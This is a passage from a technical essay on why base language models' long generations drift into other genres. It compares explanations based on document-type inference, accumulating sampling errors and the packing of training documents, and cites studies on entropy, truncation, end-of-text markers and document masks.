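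In the largest study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), post-trained models had to identify an author from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were public, so the model could not have memorised them.

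Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the author was. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. Subject matter also helped, since some clues remained after an AI model reworded the text. These results make it plausible that the underlying base models contain detailed information about authors, but they don't show that a base model uses this information when it continues a story.

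The simulator account also has a problem with long stories, because small differences in probability accumulate. If each token of a story is 1% more probable in fiction than in some other type of document, 4,000 tokens favour fiction by more than 10¹⁷ to 1, and one strange sentence could not overturn that. Long stories should therefore rarely change genre, except into types that would have looked the same up to that point, such as dream fiction with a Victorian setting or an exam paper that begins with a long extract. A recipe would have looked different from the start, so if stories often turned into recipes with no end-of-text marker in between, inference about document type would be a poor explanation.

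### Inference or pattern matching

A sceptic can accept the evidence about authors and still doubt that "inference" explains anything. Perhaps a base model has just learnt to associate misplaced phones with dreams and loops with GPT-2, as it has learnt to follow "once upon" with "a time". The mixture formula can't show which explanation is right, because it is a rule of probability that fits any model's predictions if one is free to choose the types. If every document had its own type, for example, the formula would predict nothing because it would fit any result.

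Defenders of the account can reply that a short, fixed list of types does make predictions. It should indicate which new genre will follow which anomaly:

| Anomaly in a story | Where it would be less surprising | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A phone in a Victorian parlour | dream or time-slip fiction, parody | the characters notice, or somebody wakes up |
| One word repeated for many lines | an article about language models | commentary on the output |
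| A character's name changes halfway | unedited amateur fiction | an author's note or a reader's correction |
| Numbers beside every fifth line | an exam paper or a school edition | questions or notes on the passage |

The first two rows match the cases that Alexander reports, and the other two are untested. A model that had only memorised pairs, such as phones with dreams, could also get the first two right. The two explanations give different predictions when clues have to be combined. If the Victorian story begins with "My history homework, by Daisy, age 9", the phone is probably a child's mistake, so a model that infers the kind of document should continue the story as before, while one that had only memorised the pair would still produce a dream. It takes formal tests to determine whether models' probabilities combine clues as Bayes' rule requires.

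The account is also easy to adjust to fit results after the fact. Janus's notes quote another user's impression that code-davinci-002 glossed over inconsistencies, or worked them into a surreal narrative if they became too obvious. GPT-4's base version, by contrast, often failed to continue normally when nothing in a story explained its incoherence. Several times it produced text scolding Janus for letting it generate gibberish, then emitted an end-of-text marker. Janus did not yet have permission to share these outputs, so readers cannot check them.

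One possible explanation is that GPT-4 gave more weight to the possibility that it was continuing bad machine-written text. It would have been right to do so, and newer models seem better at recognising such text. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a post-trained model from 2024, scored 55% at telling human from AI prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. But someone who had seen only the older base model's surreal stories would have expected more of the same from GPT-4. To predict the difference, a researcher would have to estimate, before planting the anomaly, how much weight each model gives to each type of document.

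## The view that sampling errors push the text into another genre

According to the sampling-error view, something odd, like the phone in the Victorian parlour, can get into a story by chance. During training, a base model predicts each token from text that people wrote. In a rollout, more and more of its input is text that it generated itself. Sampling eventually produces an unlikely token, which makes the text slightly odd. The model then predicts from that odd text, so another odd token becomes a little more likely. These departures accumulate until the text no longer resembles a story.

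### Small errors and long rollouts

Researchers call the mismatch between training and sampling *exposure bias*. A model can do very well in training and still be affected by it. Training minimises the model's average loss on human text, where the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Suppose a model puts 0.1% of its probability at every step on tokens that no person would write there. The tokens people do write then become 0.1% less probable, and the average loss rises by about 0.001 nats per token, which is tiny compared with a typical value of around 2 nats. But over a rollout of 4,000 tokens, the chance of sampling at least one token that no person would write is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%.

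*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) argues that errors accumulate in generated text and make it worse, and that perplexity, a standard score based on average surprise, fails to capture this.

Others think exposure bias is overrated. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, point out that training a model to predict human text also brings the distribution of the whole texts it generates closer to that of human texts. A perfect model would have no errors to accumulate. Exposure bias may therefore just be a name for the effects of ordinary prediction error, and *Generalization in Generation* (2019) notes that nobody had managed to separate the two. For genre shifts, this distinction matters less than whether a model's errors are large enough to push a long text into another genre.

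### What one surprising token does

G. and Lindsey measured the effect of a single token on the next prediction. They gave the base version of Llama-3.1-70B fifty passages of web text and noted the entropy, H, at the end of each. Then they appended one token and measured how the entropy changed, repeating this with tokens that ranged from likely to very unlikely. If S is the surprise of the added token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

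(change in H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

For the base model, b was close to zero. Entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's distribution, and it therefore changes only when a token is more or less surprising than that average. If a were 0.2 (an invented value) and the entropy were 2 nats, a token with a surprise of 2 nats would leave the entropy unchanged. A token with a surprise of 6 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 400, would raise it by 40% to 2.8 nats. The model would then spread its probability more widely, increasing the chance of drawing another unlikely token.

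This relation fits the temperature results described earlier. At temperature 1, the average surprise of the sampled tokens equals the entropy, so the rises and falls in entropy cancel out. At lower temperatures, the program picks likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities call for, which lowers the entropy. Higher temperatures have the opposite effect.

The flat entropy line at temperature 1 is some evidence against the sampling-error view, because accumulating errors should make entropy rise. But the line is an average over only twenty texts. If one rollout in twenty went off course, more than a third of samples that size would contain no such rollout.

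*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), a much larger study, did find a rise in entropy. It tested base models with between about 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story from Reddit or a solution to a programming problem, and sampled up to 1,024 more at temperature 1, with 5,000 examples of each kind. A perfect model's entropy at each position would match its average log loss on human text. On the articles and stories, the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of generated text rose. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported a similar drift in GPT-2.

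Larger models did little better on the articles and stories. Cao and colleagues explain this by assuming, as a simplification, that any token that appeared only once in training derails everything after it. At each step, the chance of sampling such a token is the same. More training data reduces this chance, but only slowly, because a larger collection also contains more rare words. With word frequencies like those in the Reddit stories, a thousand times more data would roughly halve it. For the programs, the same increase would cut it to about a tenth.

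If sampling errors cause genre shifts, a large base model should switch genre partway through a story about as often as a small one, but less often partway through a program. The entropy results alone don't establish that these errors are the cause, because a change of genre could itself raise the entropy. For example, an encyclopedia article becomes harder to predict when it turns into a list of product names.

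### Whether a base model discounts its own slips

Somebody who typed "Elena" instead of "Ines" would go back and correct it. A base model cannot do that, but it could reduce the effect of the error by giving less weight to text it generated itself.

G. and Lindsey found no sign of this. The base Llama model's entropy was almost the same on answers from its own post-trained version and from each of four other post-trained models. The base model had written none of those answers, so their experiment with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 is a more direct test. Its base version was no more certain when processing its own text than text from other models.

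Average entropy is a crude measure, and a model could recognise its own text without becoming more or less certain about the next token. The base version of GPT-4, for example, seems to have recognised gibberish in Janus's sessions. But this kind of recognition doesn't keep a story going, because if the model treats the text as bad machine output, the most likely continuation may be a complaint about it.

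A base model's topic depends much more than a post-trained model's on which tokens are sampled, so a stray word can become part of what the text is about. G. and Lindsey gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled fifty answers to each at temperature 1. For every request, the post-trained version concentrated on fewer topics. The researchers conclude that its topic is set before its first token. When they began its answer with a different topic, its entropy rose, while the base version's fell, presumably because the added words narrowed down what could follow.

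Post-trained models also have fewer chances to make sampling errors. In a post-trained Llama's own chat answers, the median entropy was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 when the same model processed web text.

### Temperature and truncation in very long texts

Lowering the temperature or truncating the distribution should reduce sampling errors. In the base models that Cao and colleagues tested, a temperature slightly below 1 reduced the entropy but made the models worse at predicting human text. These methods reduce errors partly by excluding unusual things that people do write.

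The most detailed evidence on very long texts comes only from post-trained models. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, asked ten of them for novels of at least 30,000 words, using eight premises. They disabled the end-of-text marker, generated 16,000 tokens, and had a language model score passages of 1,500 tokens from 1 to 10. They tried top-k, top-p and newer sampling rules. With their settings, min-p keeps tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one, and top-nσ keeps tokens whose raw scores are within one standard deviation of the highest.

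| Rule | Typical number of tokens kept, temperature 1 → 2 | Score at temperature 1, first → last passage | Texts ending in a loop at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 2, first → last passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all → all | 4.0 → 2.5 | 41% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 → about 50 | 5.2 → 2.7 | 56% | 2.0 → 1.2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 → about 90,000 | 5.2 → 2.5 | 95% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
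| Min-p | 1 → 14 | 5.2 → 2.5 | 97% | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Top-nσ | 1 → 1 | 5.2 → 2.5 | 100% | 5.1 → 2.4 |

At temperature 1, quality fell from about 5 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule. Roush and colleagues attribute failures in long texts to small sampling errors that push a model further from familiar text until it cannot recover. But most of the truncated texts at temperature 1 ended in loops, where the tokens are too predictable rather than too surprising. Loops don't fully explain the drop in quality either, because on eight of the ten models a penalty on repeated phrases cut the loop rate to between 27% and 38% but hardly changed the average score.

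At temperature 2, top-p and untruncated sampling produced word salad from the first passage, so these texts show no gradual decline. Top-k sampling at temperature 1.5 comes closest to the pattern expected from accumulating errors, since scores fell from 3.2 to 1.5 and none of the texts ended in a loop.

Much of the difference between truncation rules comes from whether the temperature is applied before or after truncation. Most software applies it first. At temperature 2 the distribution is so flat that top-p has to keep most of the vocabulary to cover 90% of the probability. In a separate experiment with shorter texts, Roush and colleagues chose the set of allowed tokens at temperature 1 and only then raised the temperature. Text sampled with min-p then kept its quality even at temperature 3. Extra randomness among plausible tokens did little harm, which supports the idea that very unlikely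 tokens lower the quality.

These scores measure quality rather than genre, so a low score could mean a loop, word salad, a dull chapter or a change into another kind of text. The models were also post-trained, and a base model might switch to another genre in cases where these models would continue the story but write it badly.

### Forcing a finished text to continue

Disabling the end-of-text marker can also cause genre shifts by itself. After the last line of a finished story, the marker may be by far the likeliest token. When the program rules it out, everything else becomes more probable. With invented numbers, and treating each continuation as a single choice:

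| What follows the last line | Marker allowed | Marker disabled |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-text marker | 0.90 | 0 |
| Another chapter | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Author's note | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Readers' comments | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Something else | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The chance of an author's note or comments rises from 5% to 50%, even though the model has made no mistake. This would affect almost every long story from a base model. In the rollouts by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, more than 96% of stories reached a marker within 4,000 tokens, so a rollout forced to 16,000 tokens would nearly always continue past the end of its story.

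In another experiment, Roush and colleagues let the models stop and told them to continue each time they did. At temperature 1, the last passages then scored between 3.8 and 4.5 instead of about 2.5, and the share of top-p texts ending in a loop fell from 95% to 50%. Letting the models stop may not account for the whole difference, because the repeated instruction may also have helped and the two experiments did not use exactly the same models.

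Researchers could record the probability of the end-of-text marker at every step, even while the marker is disabled. If a story turned into comments just after that probability peaked, the most likely cause would be the disabled marker, not a sampling error.

### Leaving one genre and arriving in another

Accumulating sampling errors can explain why a text stops being a story, but not why it becomes a convincing exam paper. If each error only made the next one more likely, the text would usually become incoherent.

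Cao and colleagues print randomly chosen excerpts from Wikipedia continuations by the base model Qwen2.5-14B. Of the three with the highest entropy, one is a garbled passage about alchemy and another is broken web code. The third lists drinks with "autoimmune syrups", reaches a numbered heading for a maple syrup recipe, and then drifts into something like lifestyle magazine copy. It takes on the layout of another genre but makes little sense.

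When sampling errors have made a text incoherent, a base model may be able to make it coherent again by itself. Tianxing He and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue passages of up to about 100 words. Its output scored only about 1% worse when it continued its own text than when it continued human text, and the gap did not grow with the length of the passage. When they replaced 30% of the words in a human passage with random ones, the output scored about 10% worse. After a passage of shuffled words, the output improved again as it went on. Even after a passage of entirely random words, the model soon produced a sentence about a party official's death from "mild cancer of the left foot".

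These passages were too short to rule out a slow accumulation of errors over thousands of tokens, but they show that readable text can follow damaged text. This model had trained only on Wikipedia, so it could return only to text like Wikipedia's. A model trained on the whole web can return to many kinds of text, and after an odd passage the most probable kind may not be a story.

Error and inference can therefore be two steps of one process, in which a sampling error makes the text odd and the model then infers what kind of document would contain it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a similar problem in models that choose actions by predicting them: the model can wrongly treat its own action as evidence about the task. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) demonstrates this with a padlock game. The training examples come from experts who know the combination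 and always get it right the first time. The model isn't given the combination, but once it has set the switches, it predicts success, because the player's choice was always correct in its training data. Further training on the model's own output reduced the problem.

Nothing outside a story can prove the generated words wrong, and a model can sometimes be right to treat them as evidence of the story's genre. If it made errors exactly as often as human writers do, the kinds of text that follow errors could also appear at the right frequency. If it makes errors more often, those kinds of text become too common. Suppose one human story in 1,000 accidentally renames its main character, and half of those are amateur posts that go on to an author's note. A model that made this error at the human rate would produce a renaming followed by an author's note in 0.05% of its stories. If it made the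 error in one story in 20, the figure would be 2.5%, fifty times as high. Each time, the model would infer from the wrong name that the story was an amateur post. That inference is reasonable for human text, but most of the wrong names in the generated stories would come from the model's own excess errors.

In this combined account, sampling largely determines how often a text leaves its genre, and inference determines which genre it moves into. Lower temperatures should make shifts rarer, but this would be weak evidence for the account, because they also suppress rare but normal changes, such as the start of a comment section.

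A better test would extend the experiment by He and colleagues to longer texts and a model trained on many genres. A researcher could give a base model two openings, one with 2,000 tokens of a human story and one with 2,000 tokens of the model's own rollout that readers still consider an ordinary story. The model would continue both at temperature 1, with the marker enabled. If slips accumulate, it should change genre more often after its own text than after the human story. If the rates were the same, any slips in the first 2,000 tokens would have had no lasting effect on genre, and the shifts would need another explanation.

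## The view that changes follow from how training documents are cut and joined

The remaining explanation is that the changes follow from how engineers prepare documents for training. Documents vary in length, but training runs most efficiently on sequences of one fixed length, so engineers join documents end to end and cut the result into equal windows. A window of 4,096 tokens holds about three web pages of average length, so it can contain both a story and a recipe. On this view, a base model that moves from a story to an unrelated recipe is producing the kind of sequence it trained on.

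### Packing step by step

Engineers call the cutting and joining of training documents *packing*. They usually shuffle the documents, put an end-of-text marker after each one, join everything into a single stream and cut the stream into windows of equal length. The model trains on each window separately, predicting every token from the ones before it in the same window.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, illustrate this with windows of eight tokens and five documents, which are 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens long. If the last token of each document is its marker, written here as #, the windows look like this:

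```
Window 1   A A A A A A A A   A has no ending
Window 2   A A A A A # B B   A has no beginning, B has no ending
Window 3   B B B B # C C C   B has no beginning, C has no ending
Window 4   C # D # E E # F   C has no beginning, D and E are whole
```

F is the first token of the next document. Document A is too long for any window, but B and C would each have fitted in one, and the procedure cut them only because of where they fell. If a document of n tokens is shorter than the window of L tokens, the chance that it is cut is (n − 1)/L. Freeburg's median DCLM document had 614 tokens, so its chance of being cut is about 30% with 2,048-token windows and 4% with 16,384-token windows.

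A 10,000-token story always spans five or six windows of 2,048 tokens, and only the last window contains its end-of-document marker. A model trained this way trains on the openings and endings of long stories, but never on an ending with the story's opening still in its input.

### What cut documents teach a model

A model does not learn to stop abruptly when a window cuts off a document's ending, because nothing in the window represents the cut. The rest of the document and its end marker are in a later window. Cutting therefore leaves the number of markers unchanged but removes context that would help a model predict them.

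A missing beginning has a more visible effect. If a cut separates the line of a program that defines a name from the lines that use it, the second window contains an undefined name. Ding and colleagues measured the effect by training models with 7 billion parameters on code. With ordinary packing, 5.1% of the programs that the model wrote for one benchmark used an undefined name. With a method that keeps documents whole wherever possible, the figure fell to 2.4%. On a second benchmark, it fell from 9.5% to 4.0%. In fiction, a similar error might be a character whom the other characters already know but the story hasn't introduced.

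*Best-fit packing* cuts only the documents that are longer than a window. It then takes the pieces from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest window that still has room for it. This needs less than 0.003% more windows than the usual procedure.

Keeping documents whole may also help models stop. Ding and colleagues asked models with 13 billion parameters to summarise news articles in three sentences. With windows of 2,048 tokens, the model trained on ordinary packing wrote 4.89 sentences on average, and the one trained on best-fit packing wrote 3.13. With windows of 8,192 tokens, where cuts are rarer, the averages were 3.72 and 3.23. This pattern is consistent with cuts causing the extra sentences, but the best-fit models also had no access to other documents in the same window during training.

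Some developers also rearrange documents before packing them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek cut one document in ten into three parts, labeled the parts with special tokens, and put the middle part last so that the model would learn to fill gaps. In these documents, the end-of-text marker follows a passage from the middle. An ordinary rollout contains none of the labels, so the rearrangement probably has little effect on where the text stops.

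### Document masks

The marker between documents is supposed to keep a model from treating a packed window as one long, incoherent document. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on windows of 2,048 tokens and used only the marker to separate the documents in them. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the marker gave the model the information it needed to infer that the text on either side was unrelated.

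The alternative is to hide the other documents. When a transformer, the type of network behind these models, predicts a token, it combines information from earlier tokens, and its *attention* weights determine how much each of them contributes. A *document mask* sets the weights for all other documents to zero. For the third token of C in window 3 above, the model would compute:

No mask: P(C₃ | B₃, B₄, B₅, B₆, #, C₁, C₂)

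Document mask: P(C₃ | C₁, C₂)

OpenAI left the mask out for efficiency, but using one now slows training only slightly. Training with a mask was 4% slower in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024), and Ding and colleagues noticed no slowdown.

Zhao and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same documents with and without a mask. With windows of 2,048 tokens, the mask lowered average perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41, where lower means better predictions. The largest relative improvement was on code, from 5.53 to 4.25. The mask helped much less in Ding and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, where it lowered perplexity from 9.64 to 9.53.

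Differences in the data might explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues mixed web pages, code, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, while Ding and colleagues used only web text. When Zhao and colleagues filled each window from a single source, without a mask, average perplexity fell to 8.83, a drop a little under half as large as the one from masking. But it hardly helped with code, so the mixture of sources can't be the whole explanation. The studies also differed in model size and amount of training.

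Both groups tested their models on single documents. Their results show that a mask helps a model predict a standalone document, but they do not show what a model does when its input contains a marker followed by other text.

Developers have moved towards masks, though not all at once:

| Model | Document mask in the first stage of training |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | no |
| Llama 3 (2024) | yes |
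| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | no |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | yes |
| Beam (2026) | yes |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the mask made little difference in standard training but was important in later training on very long sequences. A window of 100,000 tokens could hold about 80 average-length web pages, so without a mask most of the visible text would be irrelevant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the mask as a change from the previous version. Some research models are still trained without one, including those in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026).

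The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent recipe in unusual detail. Reflection, the company that built Beam, joined documents with one marker at the true end of each and cut the stream into windows of about 16,000 tokens. It cut long documents at random places, which changed each time it reused them. It limited attention to the current document, restarted token positions at each new document, and left the first token of every new document out of training. In the next stage of training, it stopped cutting documents and discarded any that were too long.

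### What happens after the marker

If someone sets the generation software to continue past a marker, the next prediction has the whole earlier document as input. Whether this resembles training depends on the recipe:

| Situation | Input for the first token after the marker | Input for later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training with no mask, as for GPT-3 | earlier document and marker | earlier document, marker and new document so far |
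| Training with a document mask only | earlier document and marker | new document so far |
| Training with a document mask and no first token, as for Beam | the model gets no training on this prediction | new document so far |
| Rollout that continues past the marker | earlier document and marker | earlier document, marker and new document so far |

Only training without masking matches the conditions of the rollout. GPT-3 was trained on many windows in which a marker separated two unrelated texts, and the best way to predict the second was to ignore the first. It should therefore begin a new document without difficulty when a marker follows a story about Ines. This change involves neither confusion about the story nor a sampling error.

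A masked model never had to ignore an earlier document in training, because the mask hid it. When a rollout continues past a marker, that document is visible, and the model has not been trained in how to use it. The model might start a clean new document anyway, return to the story as if the marker were a stray symbol, or write a recipe in which Ines is the cook. Because the situation is unfamiliar, any of these would be poor evidence about what the model learnt from its training data.

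The restarted position count is another possible mismatch, since the count would normally continue through a rollout, but it may not matter much. Ding and colleagues did not restart the count in their masked models, because their method of representing positions depends only on the distance between tokens.

To make a masked model behave normally after a marker, a user can delete everything before the marker or apply the training mask during generation. Either way, the text after the marker is a new rollout that the story before it cannot influence.

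### Whether topics and names leak across the marker

An unmasked model might also not fully ignore the earlier text. To test this, Zhao and colleagues joined pairs of unrelated documents with a marker between them and measured how much attention went to the first document while the models processed the second. The first document was 256 tokens long, and at the 256th token of the second, between 45% and 52% of the attention in the unmasked models still went to the first.

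At that point the two documents are equally long, so attention spread evenly over the tokens would give about 50%. By this measure, the models hardly distinguished the relevant document from the irrelevant one. But a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the prediction much. Transformers often put a large share of attention on the first token in the window, whatever it is, and here that token belonged to the irrelevant document. The result shows that the marker does not block attention between documents, but it does not show that words or ideas carry over from one to the other.

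Zhao and colleagues tested their masked model with a line break between documents instead of the marker, because no text ever followed the marker in that model's training. In this test, the masked model gave the irrelevant document less attention than any of the unmasked models did, which is some evidence against the idea that masked models would leak more. But because the test had no marker, it doesn't settle what happens when a rollout continues past one.

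There is better evidence that unmasked models can use relevant text from before a marker. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on web pages and rewritten versions of the same pages, with markers between documents and no mask. They either shuffled all the texts or put the versions of each page next to each other. The models predicted ordinary web text better when the versions were next to each other. Both arrangements used the same texts, so the benefit probably came from what the models learnt by using one version to predict the next.

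A model trained without masking between documents learns to ignore the earlier document only to the extent that neighbouring documents are unrelated. If engineers fill each training window from one source, as Zhao and colleagues did in one experiment, the model could learn that code follows code and encyclopedia articles follow encyclopedia articles. The document it generates after a boundary marker would then partly reflect the one before it.

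Leakage of names would be easy to measure directly. A researcher could give a model the story about Ines, then a marker, then "My neighbour is called", and record the probability of "Ines". The researcher would then repeat the test with the name changed to "Elena" throughout the story. The name has leaked if "Ines" is more probable after the original story than after the changed one, for example 1 in 100 compared with 1 in 10,000.

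### How a model chooses the first word after a marker

Some people have typed an end-of-text marker into a chat product to see what would happen. One user got a synopsis of a television series, an answer about fish tongues and a short program for averaging a list of numbers. The user asked how the model had chosen the first word, and therefore the subject.

The program draws the first word after a marker from the model's probabilities, as it does every other word. In an unmasked base model, training has pushed these probabilities towards how often each word begins a training document. If 4% of the training documents begin with "The", then "The" should have a probability of about 4%.

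A base model doesn't need to choose a subject before this draw. "The" could begin a synopsis, a news report or an essay on fish. "import" is much more informative, since it probably begins a program. Each further token narrows the possibilities, and the subject may become clear only after several words. At temperature 0, the same marker would lead to the same document every time.

Chat products complicate this answer because they put other text around the user's message, so the model has more than the marker to work with. They also use post-trained models, and G. and Lindsey's experiments suggest that these determine more of the topic before the first token.

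Beam's first stage of training did not include predicting the first word of a document. The model's probabilities for that word come from what it learnt elsewhere, so they may not match how often real documents begin with each word.

### How likely a marker is at each token

Markers have a hazard too, just as changes of genre do. Suppose it is a constant 1 in 2,000. The share of rollouts that reach 4,000 tokens without a marker is then

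(1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

Real base models seem to stop sooner. In the story rollouts by Cheng and colleagues, between 0.05% and 3.25% reached 4,000 tokens. If the chance of stopping were the same at every token, it would have to be about 1 in 530 for Qwen3-8B, 1 in 800 for Gemma-3-12B and 1 in 1,170 for Llama-3.1-8B to produce those figures.

But no good model would have a constant hazard. A marker is very unlikely after "She lit the" and much more likely after "The End". Suppose paragraphs are 100 tokens long, and the hazard is zero inside a paragraph and 1 in 20 at the end of each. About 12.9% of rollouts would reach 4,000 tokens, nearly the same as before, but every marker would come at a paragraph break.

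The hazard also depends on how much text has already appeared, because different kinds of document have different lengths. Kim and colleagues report an average of 1,243 tokens for their sample of DCLM. If the hazard were constant, half of the documents would be shorter than about 860 tokens. Freeburg's median was 614, which suggests more short documents and more very long ones than a constant hazard would produce. The two samples may not be strictly comparable.

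A mixture of document types has this effect. Suppose that 90% of documents are short posts with a hazard of 1 in 500 and 10% are long stories with a hazard of 1 in 10,000, and that nothing except length distinguishes them:

| Tokens so far | Share of documents still running | Share of those that are long stories | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1 in 550 |
| 2,000 | 9.8% | 83% | 1 in 2,400 |
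| 4,000 | 6.7% | 99.6% | 1 in 9,200 |

The overall hazard falls by a factor of about 17, although it is constant within each document type. By 4,000 tokens, the absence of a marker is strong evidence about the type of document. A model that used this evidence would assign more probability to long types such as novels as a rollout went on, and would become less likely to stop.

Within a single type, the hazard can rise instead. Bai, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics of the Unwritten*, gave GPT-2 models short human-written stories from Reddit, averaging 368 words, and found that the end-of-text marker ranked higher among all possible next tokens at the ends of later paragraphs. A rollout's hazard could therefore rise as a story approaches its ending, then fall if the story continues past that point and begins to look like a novel.

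### Learning when to stop

The same experiments show how much a model's ability to stop depends on how its training data is prepared. Bai and colleagues used a Chinese version of GPT-2 whose training text had no end-of-text markers. Given the beginning of a school essay, it always wrote until it reached the length limit. After further training on 1,615 essays with a marker at the end of each, it ended 76% of its essays. When the researchers also marked the end of every paragraph, the figure rose to 93%.

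The English version of GPT-2 had trained with markers, but a single line break could almost prevent it from using them. Before any further training, the researchers measured the perplexity of the marker at the true end of each Reddit story. The average was about 103, or a probability of roughly 1 in 100, when the text stopped right after the last sentence, and about 26,500 when a line break came after that sentence. GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so after a line break the marker was hardly more likely than under uniform guessing. Presumably few documents in its training data had a line break just before the marker.

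### Why packing does not explain most genre shifts

Packing explains boundary crossings well, at least in unmasked models, but it is a much weaker explanation for a story that turns into exam questions with no marker in between. The standard procedure puts a marker at every join inside a window, so a model that has learnt this pattern should produce a marker before it starts an unrelated document. If a training document changes partway through with no marker, the change was there before packing, perhaps because text extraction ran a story and its comments together.

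Packing would explain genre shifts directly if engineers joined documents without markers, because a model would then learn to change documents without warning. But the models people usually study were trained on documents separated by markers.

GPT-2's trouble with line breaks suggests a less direct way that document boundaries could cause genre shifts. If a model of this kind finishes a story and then generates a line break, it becomes very unlikely to generate an end-of-text marker, so it continues with something else, such as an author's note or a second story. Disabling the marker has a similar effect, but here the cause is a detail of the training data. The evidence comes from one small, old model, and newer models may have been trained on documents that end with line breaks.

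Cutting a document can also remove the warning that its genre will change. An exam paper may begin with "Read the passage and answer the questions below". If a window boundary falls just after that line, the next window looks like an ordinary story until the questions begin. A model trained on many such windows would learn that stories sometimes turn into exam questions without warning, and would correctly assign that change some probability. The shift from story to questions is already in the exam paper, and the cut only makes it harder to predict.

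The topic of the new text usually shows whether packing could have joined it to the previous one. With random packing, the document after the lighthouse story would almost never mention Ines. If the new text contains a question about why Ines lit the lamp early, the change is very unlikely to come from unrelated documents being packed together in training.

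## Whether the changes fit consistent beliefs about document type

When a story about Ines turns into questions about Ines, packing is an unlikely cause, and inference about the document type is a plausible one. It is unclear how literally to take the "posterior" in that explanation. On a strict reading, a base model predicts as if it held one set of probabilities over document types and updated them by Bayes' rule after every token. On a loose reading, the model has learnt that some kinds of text tend to follow others, and "posterior" is a convenient name for these associations. Its predictions might then imply different probabilities for "exam paper" depending on how the probability is measured.

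This matters to anyone trying to estimate a model's probabilities by counting genre shifts. Under the strict reading, the share of rollouts that turn into exam papers should match the probability found by other measurements of the same model, but the two could differ widely if only the loose reading is right.

### A limit on how often novels should turn into something else

In this section, *doubt* means the probability that a text is anything other than a novel. If every document has one fixed type and the program draws each token from the model's own unaltered probabilities, the doubt rises after some tokens and falls after others, but its expected next value, given the text so far, equals its present value. Statisticians call such a quantity a *martingale*.

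The earlier example of the exam paper shows why. Before the line "Questions 1 and 2 refer to the passage above", the probability of an exam paper was 10%. The line appears about 1% of the time and raises that probability to 99%. The other 99% of the time something else appears, and the probability slips to about 9.1%. Weighted by how often they happen, the two results average out at the starting value:

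0.0101 × 0.991 + 0.9899 × 0.0909 ≈ 0.100

A rare, large rise balances a common, small fall. A predictable rise would mean that the doubt had been too low to begin with.

Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far a martingale can climb if it never goes below zero. The chance that it ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. A model with 2% doubt that it is writing a novel should therefore reach 50% doubt in at most

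0.02 / 0.5 = 4%

of rollouts, however long they run. To see this, imagine stopping each rollout as soon as its doubt reaches 50%. The average doubt must still be 2%, so the stopped rollouts can make up at most one in 25. This application of the inequality to genre shifts is a derivation made here, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

For a clear shift, with 99% doubt, the limit is just above 2%. Consistent beliefs also imply that about half of the rollouts that reach exactly 50% doubt should turn out to be novels after all.

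The test needs a measurement of the 2% doubt that is separate from the shifts. If a researcher estimated the doubt by running thousands of rollouts and counting the finished texts that are not novels, the limit would hold for any language model, however erratic, because the doubt and the shifts would come from the same probabilities. A researcher could instead estimate the doubt from the network's internal activity, or append "The passage above comes from a" and compare the probabilities of "novel" and "test". Another option is to use the share of real documents with similar openings that turn out not to be novels, although a perfectly consistent model could fail that version of the test by being wrong about real documents.

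If the true figure were 8%, about 190 rollouts from one opening would give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. The reason for an excess would still be unclear. Types may change within documents, the sampling settings may have altered the model's probabilities, or the measured doubt may be inconsistent with what the model generates. The details of the shifts would help to separate these:

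| Result for rollouts that start with 2% doubt | What it favours |
|---|---|
| At most 4% reach 50% doubt, and the average doubt stays level | inference with consistent beliefs, or copying of pages that seldom change |
| More than 4% do, at the points where real pages change | copying of pages that change partway |
| More than 4% do, mostly after tokens that people rarely write | sampling errors |
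| The excess disappears at temperature 1 with no truncation and the end-of-text marker enabled | none of the views, since the settings caused it |
| The new type appears only after an end-of-text marker | packing, and these cases do not count because a new document has begun |

As with the mixture formula, the researcher would have to fix the list of types beforehand, or the model would always pass.

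### Documents with a fixed concept and a moving state

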